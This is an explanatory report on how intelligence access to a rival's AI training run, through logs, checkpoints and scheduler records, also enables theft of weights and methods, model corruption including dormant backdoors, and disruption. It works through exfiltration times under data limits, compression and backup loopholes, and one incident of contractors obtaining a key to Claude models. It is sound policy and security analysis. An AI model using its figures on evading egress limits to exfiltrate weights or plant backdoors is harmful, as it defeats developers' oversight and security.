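# Why intelligence access to a rival's AI training run also enables theft or corruption

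## Training runs, network intrusions and the terms used

A large AI model gets its abilities from a training run, the weeks or months of computation in which it learns from data. A government that wants to know how far a rival's run has progressed and how capable the model is likely to be will find the best evidence on the rival's own computers. An intelligence service that breaks in to read that evidence may also be able to copy the model, corrupt it or stop the run. Whoever discovers the intrusion then has to judge which of these the intruder intended, and that is hard without knowing what a run consists of.

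### From data to finished model

Most leading developers keep the details of their runs private. But *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained six models. The team also released the data, code, logs and intermediate copies of the models.

Models are trained on text, some of it machine-generated, which software splits into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and a program measures the error and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct token more likely next time. The weights are numbers that hold everything the model has learned, and anyone who has them, along with compatible software, can run the model. Engineers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which here means weights.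 Each round of adjustment is called a step and uses a batch of millions of tokens. The average error over the batch is the loss, and a falling loss is the clearest sign that training is working.

The largest K2 model has about 375 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training added 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, such as long documents and worked reasoning. In post-training, the team trained separate copies of the model on tasks like search and tool use, with an automatic checker scoring the results. They then merged the copies into one and finished with a round of training on demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days. Each stage started from the saved output of the previous one, so an early change can carry through to the finished model.

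A training run takes place on a cluster, a set of linked machines that hold AI chips. *MoFa* (2025), a study of how to predict training speed, reports that a run typically uses tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each K2 machine held eight Nvidia H200 chips, and a fast network linked the machines. A job scheduler is software that decides which programs run on which machines. The K2 Team used a scheduler named Slurm on machines shared with other projects, and gave its training jobs their own accounts and priority levels.

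The chips work in lockstep. Each processes a share of the batch, and they must exchange results before the next step can begin, so one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. Breakdowns are frequent. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-chip cluster by the infrastructure company Lablup, cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips.

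Developers guard against breakdowns by saving checkpoints, copies from which a run can resume. According to *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026), a checkpoint stores the weights, the step number and the state of the optimizer, the procedure that decides how far to shift each weight. Training can also continue from the weights alone, as it did when the K2 Team discarded the optimizer state partway through pre-training its largest model. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and kept roughly one in twenty for the long term. A scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, outside the cluster.

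During the run, software keeps logs, which record the loss, the training speed and machine faults. Lablup's analysis used 751 separate measurements from a monitoring system shared by five organisations. Every half hour, a K2 Team program read the latest 35 minutes of loss figures. If the loss had jumped too high for too long, the program returned the run to a checkpoint from before the jump. Jumps were common. On the largest model, the team went back further than the latest checkpoint 40 times, once by 4,217 steps, and during one stretch the run restarted more than 40 times from the same checkpoint. An engineer looking for deliberate interference would have to distinguish it from ordinary problems like these.

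Some of a developer's knowledge is not in the weights or logs of the main training run. Before training its largest model, the K2 Team tried different batch sizes on small ones. Halving the batch cut the final training loss by roughly 3 to 5 per cent, though the improvement was smaller on text outside the training data, and in one case there was none. The team therefore halved the batch size it had planned for the large model. Findings like this, which make a model better or cheaper to train, are called algorithmic insights. The K2 Team published its insights, but a commercial developer would usually treat them as trade secrets.

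### The example run

An invented run with round numbers is easier to calculate with than any real one.

| Quantity | Value in the example run |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 trillion, all active for every token |
| Training data | 20 trillion tokens |
| Total computation | 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations |
| Chips | 50,000, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second |
| Duration | about 69 days |
| Batch | 20 million tokens a step |
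| Steps | 1 million, at six seconds each |

The total number of operations comes from a common rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, help produce the model's guess, and the other four help determine how each weight should change. Multiplying 6 by 10¹² parameters and by 2 × 10¹³ (20 trillion) tokens gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The 50,000 chips together perform 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so the run takes 6 million seconds, or 69.4 days. Dividing the 20 trillion tokens into batches of 20 million gives the million steps.

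These numbers are illustrative, but the token and step counts are close to real ones. Training K2's 32-billion-parameter model took 1.1 million steps of 19.9 million tokens each, or 21.9 trillion tokens in total. The example model is about thirty times larger. For simplicity, the example runs every token through every parameter. The largest K2 model uses only about 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters for each token, and a trillion-parameter model with the same proportions would need about a sixteenth of the computation.

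The 69-day estimate also excludes time lost to breakdowns. If the interruption rate Meta reported rose in proportion to the number of chips, the example run would be interrupted about once an hour. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, or 25 minutes, each interruption would lose about 12 minutes of work on average, plus the time to restart. A real run on this scale would therefore take noticeably longer than 69 days unless its operators saved checkpoints more often or had more reliable machines.

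### Theft, corruption and disruption

Computer security specialists usually sort the harm an intruder can do by whether it damages confidentiality, integrity or availability. In OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry that follows the American standards agency NIST, confidentiality means that only authorised people see information, integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that people can reach and use it when they need to. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an example of each loss in AI, in which an intruder steals the weights, plants a backdoor in the model (a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off), or knocks out a data centre. In plainer words, these are theft, corruption and disruption.

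Theft over a network is called exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. The term covers algorithmic insights as well as weights. Because the thief takes a copy, the owner finds nothing missing. Exfiltration and monitoring a rival's progress by reading its logs are both breaches of confidentiality. They differ in which files the intruder takes and how much those files are worth.

An attacker who corrupts a model can aim to degrade it or subvert it. Degradation makes the model worse, such as less intelligent or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve the attacker, as when a coding model writes insecure programs whenever it meets a certain phrase. Banerjee and Aarne call degradation "sabotage", which ordinarily also covers wrecking the machines. They expect degradation to be fairly easy to catch, because a weakened model does worse on standard tests, whereas a backdoor can stay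 dormant through testing if nobody happens on the trigger.

These categories sometimes overlap. An intruder who deletes a checkpoint has damaged integrity by OpenSSF's definition. But if no other recent copy survives, the owner loses computing time, and the effect is hard to distinguish from disruption.

### Collecting and attacking

A foothold is any continuing unauthorised access to a network. It may rest on software, stolen credentials, altered hardware or a cooperative employee. An implant is software or hardware that an intruder leaves in place to keep a foothold. What a foothold allows depends on its permissions. Read access lets an intruder see and copy files, and write access lets them change or delete files. On a training cluster, an intruder with read access to the logs can follow the loss, and one with read access to a checkpoint can steal the model. Corrupting the run requires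 write access to something that feeds it, such as the data, the training code or a checkpoint. Stopping the run requires similar write access or control over the job scheduler. Legitimate tools often combine these kinds of access. For example, K2's loss monitor both reads the loss and rewinds the run.

Writers on computer security distinguish network exploitation, which collects information, from network attack, which alters or disrupts systems. Herbert Lin, a computer scientist who has written widely on offensive cyber operations, describes exploitation as nondestructive, with the intruder disturbing as little as possible while extracting information. An attack, in Lin's terms, leaves the adversary's systems unavailable or untrustworthy.

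The National Academies' *Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation* attributes the technical difference between the two kinds of operation to the payload alone, meaning the action the intruder carries out once inside. Both kinds also need a vulnerability and access to it. In the study's analogy of a filing cabinet, the vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick, the access is a way of reaching the cabinet, and the payload is what the intruder does after opening it, which would be destroying or altering the papers in an attack and copying them in spying. Since everything up to the payload can be the same, the target may not be able to tell easily which kind of operation it has found, and may make a bad decision as a result.

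The 2018 edition of *JP 3-12*, the US armed forces' manual on cyberspace operations, distinguishes attack from exploitation differently. It counts an action as attack if it noticeably degrades, disrupts or destroys some function of the target, or manipulates information so as to produce such effects in the physical world. Everything else that US forces do in a foreign network is exploitation, including "positioning cyberspace capabilities to facilitate follow-on actions". Pre-positioning, which means gaining access in advance so that an attack is possible later, therefore counts as exploitation, and an operation correctly labelled that way may still threaten the target.

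This definition fits a subverted model poorly. Under a literal reading of the manual, a backdoor hidden in a rival's model would count as exploitation until it did some damage, because the model would keep working until then. Lin's wording fits better, because a model becomes untrustworthy as soon as an intruder plants a backdoor in it. For intrusions by other countries, the manual recommends the neutral phrase "malicious cyberspace activity" because the intruder's objectives may be uncertain.

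International relations scholars have long called the trouble that such uncertainty causes the security dilemma. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, argued that groups with no higher authority over them gather power to be safe, but this makes their neighbours less safe, so the neighbours prepare for the worst. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself reduce the security of others, whatever it intends. One of his examples was the British navy, which Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open but which threatened any country that had a coast, overseas trade or colonies. Jervis thought the dilemma would nearly disappear if the means of protection were useless for attack, because a peaceful state could then show its intentions by what it acquired, but he accepted that many weapons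 serve both purposes. Ben Buchanan has since applied the argument to computer networks, where a state that breaks in for its own protection also learns things that would help it attack, as Kello (2017) explains in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*.

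## What a foreign intelligence service needs to know about a run, and where that information is kept

Whether a state needs to break into a rival's network depends on what it wants to know and how much of that it can learn from outside. Learning about rival projects is now an official task in the United States. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommends that agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" that may affect national security. Frontier projects are those that build the most capable models. The plan assigns the work to the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council, the White House's science office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The recommendation appears among measures to speed up the use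 of AI and does not specify how to collect the intelligence. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) discussed it under the plainer heading "Monitoring Foreign Capabilities".

A foreign intelligence service would need to know five things about a training run: whether it exists, how large it is, how far along it is, how capable the model is, and what the rival wants it for. Most public research on how to find these things out comes from people who study verification, which is how countries that had agreed to limit AI could check on one another. These researchers usually assume that the other side is a well-resourced state with something to hide, so much of what they conclude also applies to spying.

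### Whether the run exists

The building is the easiest thing to find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group compiles its public database of AI data centres. Its analysts start from news reports, company statements and building permits, then buy satellite images of the likely site. They look for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. Epoch AI estimates that the database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. An intelligence agency, with its own satellites and secret sources, should be able to find more data centres.

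Large data centres are easier to detect by satellite than small ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Analysts often express quantities of other chips in H100-equivalents. The limit comes from cooling. A 10 MW data centre needs cooling towers but only about 2,000 square metres of floor, and in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the towers make it stand out. A 1 MW data centre has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or hotel, and a 0.1 MW one fits in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure rests on one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it.

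The example run, with 50,000 chips, is well above the limit, but a state could try to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible under water. The main obstacle is that large runs need hands-on maintenance, and the example run would break down often enough to make this a serious problem. Repairs are much easier in mines and excavated caverns, and a government could pass off the digging as civil engineering.

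Developers are also learning to spread one run across several sites, which is partly why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips in preference to data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect analysts could trace much of the remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which would roughly limit the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is twenty times the size of the example cluster, and knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest also using customs records and bank transactions. They list ways to evade both, such as shell companies, older chips and domestic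 chip manufacture.

The people who work on a run also hold information about it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the contributors whom developers had named for three models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would know something, such as the staff who build and maintain data centres. Any of these people might talk, so human sources could in principle help with all five questions. But Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of national intelligence work (human, signals and cyber) as unclear. A government could confine a secret run to a small group that it had vetted and kept under surveillance, and AI may reduce the number of people a run needs. Baker and colleagues rank satellite images and open sources lower still, as supplements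 that a determined state could evade.

This evidence shows that a rival has chips, a place to put them and staff who know how to use them, but it does not quite establish that a run is under way. The job scheduler's records, inside the cluster, would come close to proving that. In the example run, they would show one job occupying 6,250 eight-chip machines for weeks, which few things other than a large training run would require.

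### How large it is

From outside, electrical power is the best guide to size. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove. From this it works out the site's IT power, which is the power the computing equipment uses. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It now expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

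Scher and Thiergart give about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment, which would raise the figure to nearly 1.5 kW. At an assumed 1.4 kW, the example run's 50,000 chips draw 70 MW. Cooling and electrical losses would raise the whole site's demand to between 84 and 98 MW, using Epoch AI's default multipliers of 1.2 and 1.4.

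An outside observer works in the opposite direction, from power to computation. The table shows what the observer would conclude if the power estimate were correct, or wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way.

| | Low estimate | Correct estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 50 MW | 70 MW | 98 MW |
| Chips, at 1.4 kW each | 36,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 |
| Operations a second, at 4 × 10¹⁴ per chip | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ |
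| Operations in 69.4 days | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁶ |

The range is narrow because the table assumes that the observer knows what the chips are and how heavily they are used. Neither is visible from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that satellites cannot see indoor hardware. It also cites two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use were all hard to determine from images. Epoch AI's later results suggest they were too pessimistic about power use, but Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner had bought by the time the building opened.

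A wrong guess about the chips can matter more than an error in the power estimate. Scher and Thiergart put the growth in computation per watt at about 1.6-fold a year, so mistaking chips for a model two years newer would inflate the result about 2.6 times. The country of origin also matters, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry on a data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. With a similar mix of Huawei chips, the 70 MW in the example would power the equivalent of only about 33,000 H100s.

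Power does give an upper bound on the size of a run. Epoch AI uses a theoretical peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, about five times what each chip in the example sustains. If all 50,000 chips were H100s running at that peak for 69.4 days, they would perform 5.9 × 10²⁶ operations. An observer confident of the 70 MW figure and of the chips could therefore rule out a run ten times larger than the example at that site in that time.

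Bounds like this are good enough for broad comparisons between countries. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee. None of the errors described above would close a gap that large.

Someone with access to the cluster could read the exact number of machines from the scheduler's records instead of estimating it. The training program's configuration file lists the number of parameters, the batch size and the planned number of steps, and multiplying these gives the 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations directly.

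### How far along it is

Measuring power draw is almost no help in working out how far a run has progressed. The example run has completed 144,000 of its million steps by day 10 and 864,000 by day 60, but on both days the same chips are doing the same calculations and drawing 70 MW.

An observer who knew when the run began could count the days, but events can rarely be dated that precisely from outside evidence. To judge whether a building at Horinger is operating, Epoch AI looks for blurred colours where fans are spinning, water vapour above the cooling towers, and parked cars. On 5 March 2026, one building had its cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane still stood over it. By 12 May, the fans were turning and cars were parked in front. The 68 days between the two observations are about as long as the whole example run. Even knowing the exact day a building opened would not show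 when a particular run started inside it.

The cluster could also be using the same electricity to serve users. Serving takes two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training. For a model of a trillion parameters, that is 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so a cluster performing 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second could process 10 million tokens a second for users and draw roughly the same power as in training. Infrared images don't show what the chips are working on either. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, but a building does that whenever its chips are busy.

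Electricity records alone might not be enough to identify the site as an AI data centre, because cryptocurrency mines also use power at a steady rate around the clock, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. US officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. Electricity records are also not always a fully outside source. Wasil and colleagues discuss monitoring energy without a rival's cooperation using grid data obtained through espionage, which could mean a break-in at the electricity company.

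More detailed measurements might separate training from serving. Baker and colleagues think power readings could help classify what chips are doing, but are too coarse to verify most rules without other evidence. Scher and Thiergart expect this classification to be difficult when a state is trying to disguise its activity, but more feasible with temporary access to the developer's code, which would supply correctly labelled examples for comparison. A spy with that access would probably have better evidence than power readings. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect that reliably telling training from serving would at first require inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips, which would need the government's consent.

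The logs show how far a run has progressed, because each entry gives the step number and the loss. Someone who read "step 144,000" and knew the planned total could tell that the example run was 14 per cent complete. Some of these logs may be stored outside the cluster, especially if several organisations share a monitoring system, as in Lablup's case.

An observer could still misread the step number. A run can go back to an earlier checkpoint, and a rewind as long as the K2 Team's longest would set the example run back seven hours. Mid-training and post-training also follow pre-training, so an observer who ignored them would expect a usable model too early.

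### How capable the model is

Governments care about a run mainly because of what the finished model will be able to do, and outside evidence is weakest on that point. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues this at length in response to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They argue that major powers will deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. For that to work, each side must be able to tell how close the other is.

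Arnold thinks the proposal relies too heavily on chips, computing power and data centres, which are important but unreliable proxies for progress. New algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter just as much, and satellites cannot detect them. Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that appeared in January 2025. Its developers spent considerably less on it than American companies were spending on their leading models, and credited this partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

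R1's numbers support Arnold's view. Scher and colleagues estimate the computation behind R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the example run. The example cluster could do that in 2.3 days. Spread over 69 days, the same work would need only about 1,700 of the same chips, drawing 2.3 MW, well below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable. An analyst who watched only for large power users could have missed the run.

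Computing power still matters, because a method that works on 1,700 chips may achieve more on 50,000. Arnold accepts this and wants agencies to track chips along with talent, energy and the newer kinds of progress. But the same amount of computation produces different amounts of capability, depending on methods an outside observer does not know. Scher and colleagues similarly note that the models one can train with a fixed amount of computation get better quickly over time.

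Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be dangerous. Arnold imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. In the opposite case, they miss a powerful new architecture and do nothing. If progress comes in sudden bursts, as Arnold expects, there may be little time to correct either mistake.

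Access to the rival's computers improves the evidence, but each kind of record has drawbacks. An analyst cannot tell from the loss in the logs whether the model can write a working program or plan a cyberattack. They also cannot directly compare it with another model's loss, because loss depends on the text and on how the software splits it into tokens.

Internal evaluations, the developer's own tests of what the model can do, are more useful because someone can learn about the model's abilities by reading the results, without access to the model itself. But the tests may not cover what worries the foreign government, and the results may be mistaken or deliberately false. Arnold expects states to spread disinformation that makes them look less advanced than they are, to avoid provoking sabotage. Scher and Thiergart count confirming that evaluators have the right model among the main difficulties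 even when both sides cooperate, and they describe the science of evaluation as still at an early stage. A foreign agency reading stolen test results would face both problems and would have no one to ask about them.

To check a model's capability for itself, an agency has to run the model, or have someone else run it, and score its answers. This is easy once a model is on the market. The US plan calls for CAISI to study whether leading Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and CAISI can do this with any model it can download or query. DeepSeek released the weights of R1, so outsiders could test how good it was. A model still in training usually isn't available to customers or the public.

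A foreign agency therefore has to either obtain a checkpoint and run the weights on its own chips, or send questions to a copy that the developer is already running, perhaps through a service for the developer's own staff. Copying a checkpoint to test it is also theft of the model, whatever the agency's reason. Querying the developer's copy doesn't take the weights, but it requires more than permission to read files, because the developer's machines have to process the agency's requests. The agency could also use this access to get the model's help with its own work.

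Independent testing would not remove all doubt either. A checkpoint from day 60 of the example run has not been through post-training, so it would probably look weaker than the finished model. To estimate the finished model's capabilities, the agency would have to do some post-training of its own, which requires the weights.

Arnold also wants agencies to track a rival's methods. Evidence of a better algorithm is in the training code, the results of small experiments and the researchers' knowledge. An agency that understood a new method well enough to judge how much it would speed up a rival would usually know enough to use it. Arnold warns that spying on a rival's progress can easily become stealing the secrets needed to beat that rival.

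### What it is for

A data centre's purpose is hard to judge from its appearance. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that analysts could even tell AI data centres from others by satellite. Epoch AI has since made that distinction at Horinger, where only two of the three zones have the cooling that AI chips need. But Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much of it they use, because AI companies often rent computing power under secret agreements. Cottier and Bye think Horinger probably serves a wide range of users, on servers designed for both training and running large models.

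Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to learn to separate destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody wrecks a data centre that only runs services for consumers. Arnold is not optimistic that either the United States or China could do this accurately and in time.

Records on the cluster would help somewhat, since account names in the scheduler might show which project or customer a run belongs to. The data and tasks used in the later stages of training are more informative. A model trained to find software flaws during post-training is evidently meant to be good at it, though its owner might want either to repair the flaws or to exploit them.

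The intended use of a general-purpose model is harder still to infer, since the same weights can answer customers' questions, write software and help plan a military operation. Its owner may not have decided on all its uses when training starts, and can add new ones later. The best evidence of intent is therefore likely to be in budgets, contracts, orders and the conversations of the people in charge. A well-placed official could tell an agency what the rival plans to do with the model, which the agency might not learn even by copying every file on the cluster.

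## How access for monitoring allows theft of weights and methods

A checkpoint is the best evidence of an unfinished model's abilities, and it contains the model itself, stored as weights in an ordinary file. Reading the whole file over a network gives the reader a copy as good as the original. Anyone with read access to a checkpoint can therefore take it without getting past any further barrier.

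### Why testing a checkpoint means having the model

An agency tests a stolen checkpoint by loading the weights onto its own chips, running software that matches the model's design and scoring the answers. It can exploit the model with the same setup by putting the answers to use. Neither requires a key from the owner or further contact with the owner's machines.

The owner cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, reported that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked beyond recovery. It cites the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

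Encryption protects a stored checkpoint but not weights in use. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes weights as files that someone must decrypt and deploy before they are useful. Developers must put a new model's weights on research machines, so those machines and their credentials become targets. In the example run, the weights would be in use for 69 days, and the training program would write a new checkpoint every 25 minutes.

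A developer can let its staff test a model without letting them copy it. RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require free access to read its weights, and recommends interfaces that resist copying. An intruder who gets in through such an interface can question the model but not take its weights. This happened in April 2026 to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about the company's own report, describes how contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. They had access to that model for about two weeks but never reached the weights.

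A foreign agency could use a similar key to test a checkpoint from the middle of a run only if the developer had already put that checkpoint behind an interface.

### How long each file takes to copy

A model's weights take up far more space than its training logs. Suppose the example run logs 200 bytes per step, enough for the step number, the loss and a few other measurements. A million steps then produce 200 megabytes (MB) of logs. The weights, at the usual two bytes per parameter, take up 2 terabytes (TB), ten thousand times as much.

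A full checkpoint is larger because it includes the optimizer's state. In a common arrangement, the optimizer stores a more precise four-byte copy of each weight, plus two four-byte running averages that help set the next adjustment. With the two-byte weight, that makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a trillion parameters.

A 10-megabit-per-second connection carries 1.25 MB a second. The table shows how long each copy would take at that speed and at one-hundredth of it.

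| | Size | At 10 megabits a second | At 100 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the whole run | 200 MB | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| Weights | 2 TB | 18.5 days | 5.1 years |
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 130 days | 35 years |

A developer that limits outgoing data can make weight theft much harder, but this does almost nothing to stop an intruder from reading the logs. At 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than a quarter of the run to remove one set of weights, which gives defenders time to notice. The same theft would take 4.4 hours on an unrestricted connection of one gigabit a second. An intruder following the logs live needs to move only 200 bytes every six seconds, or about 270 bits a second. Even the slower connection in the table could carry more than 300 times that much.

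A defender can use the same figures after an intrusion to estimate what was taken. If complete traffic records show that only a few hundred megabytes left, the intruder did not take the full weights over the network, but could easily have taken the logs.

Compression could shorten the 18.5 days of copying to under five. Engineers often compress weights to about half a byte each so that a model runs on fewer chips, with some loss of quality. That would shrink the example model to 500 gigabytes.

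Ordinary backups also make the limit harder to apply. If the operators of the example run sent one full checkpoint in twenty to outside storage, they would be moving 14 TB every 8.3 hours, or about 3.7 gigabits a second, more than 300 times the 10-megabit limit. The limit would need an exception for this traffic, and the outside storage would need its own protection, because a limit on the cluster does not protect copies that have already left it.

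### What developers say they can stop

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* described the company's limits on outgoing data as "preliminary". It explained that the limits make the size of the weights an advantage for the defender, because unusual traffic can alert security systems, which then block it. Anthropic expected eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to remove the weights before being caught, even after breaking into much of the rest of its network.

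In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed these limits first among ten notable controls. Another requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, and a third prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter.

According to the report, these protections are meant to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic calls this standard AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, on its own scale. It does not cover states that can combine previously unknown software flaws, or "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which sets out the standard, originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The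 company widened the exclusion in May 2025.

This standard excludes foreign intelligence services and many of the employees they would most like to recruit. Anthropic kept the exclusion for states in its August 2026 risk report and, according to ai.rud.is, added that no frontier developer currently meets a standard that includes them. It also expected weight theft to become more attractive as it closed off easier routes. One of these is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers collected through a public interface, without access to the developer's internal systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models.

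*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic has promised to resist attackers including corporate spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that teams at those companies could extract the weights from their own cloud machines. A developer's limits on its own traffic may not stop the company that owns the hardware from taking the weights.

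Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default and that fewer accounts have standing access to systems holding weights. A default block is stricter than a limit on transfer speed because it stops small files as well as large ones, except on approved routes. But there will usually be an approved route for logs, because staff need to see them.

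Cutting the cluster off from outside networks entirely would go further. In May 2026, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, but had not focused on the corresponding physical security. It planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon and aimed to substantially harden its systems by July 2027.

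### Methods that fit in a sentence

Limits on outgoing data do little to protect algorithmic insights, because many are tiny. The K2 Team's finding about batch size amounts to an instruction to use half the planned batch. A detailed design note might be 100 kilobytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection sends in less than a tenth of a second. Even a complete training program of 50,000 lines, at 40 bytes a line, is only 2 megabytes and takes 1.6 seconds to send.

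An agency could easily pick up such insights while looking for something else. For example, the configuration file it reads to work out the size of a run also includes the batch size. If the developer had discovered that an unusual batch size worked better, the agency would have that discovery too. The agency might not recognise it, but engineers at home could compare the settings with their own. Logs contain less information about how a method works, though a loss that falls unusually fast suggests that the rival has found a method worth looking for.

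RAND has studied both kinds of theft. Its 2024 report on weights identified 38 distinct ways of getting at them and defined five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to defend than a model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. The architecture contains far less information, so an engineer could memorize it, and more people need to know it. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies. Its feasibility ratings for each attack are rough averages of expert opinion.

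RAND extended the framework in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories, covering weaknesses in people and organisations as well as in computers. Participants in a workshop of 20 AI and security specialists judged it highly feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest, to recruit people or elicit information from them, and to exploit a developer's poor procedures. Like the 2024 findings, these are expert judgements, but from a smaller group.

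The 2026 study divides insights into three kinds: methods for pre-training, methods for post-training, and ways to make a finished model run better or more cheaply. Any of these may exist in several places. A training recipe, for example, can be in the code, internal documents and its developers' memories, so a thief could copy the code, take a document or draw an engineer into conversation. Outsiders can even detect some methods from a model's answers or speed.

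A developer's most valuable methods may be easy to steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. For example, they say the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most large language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

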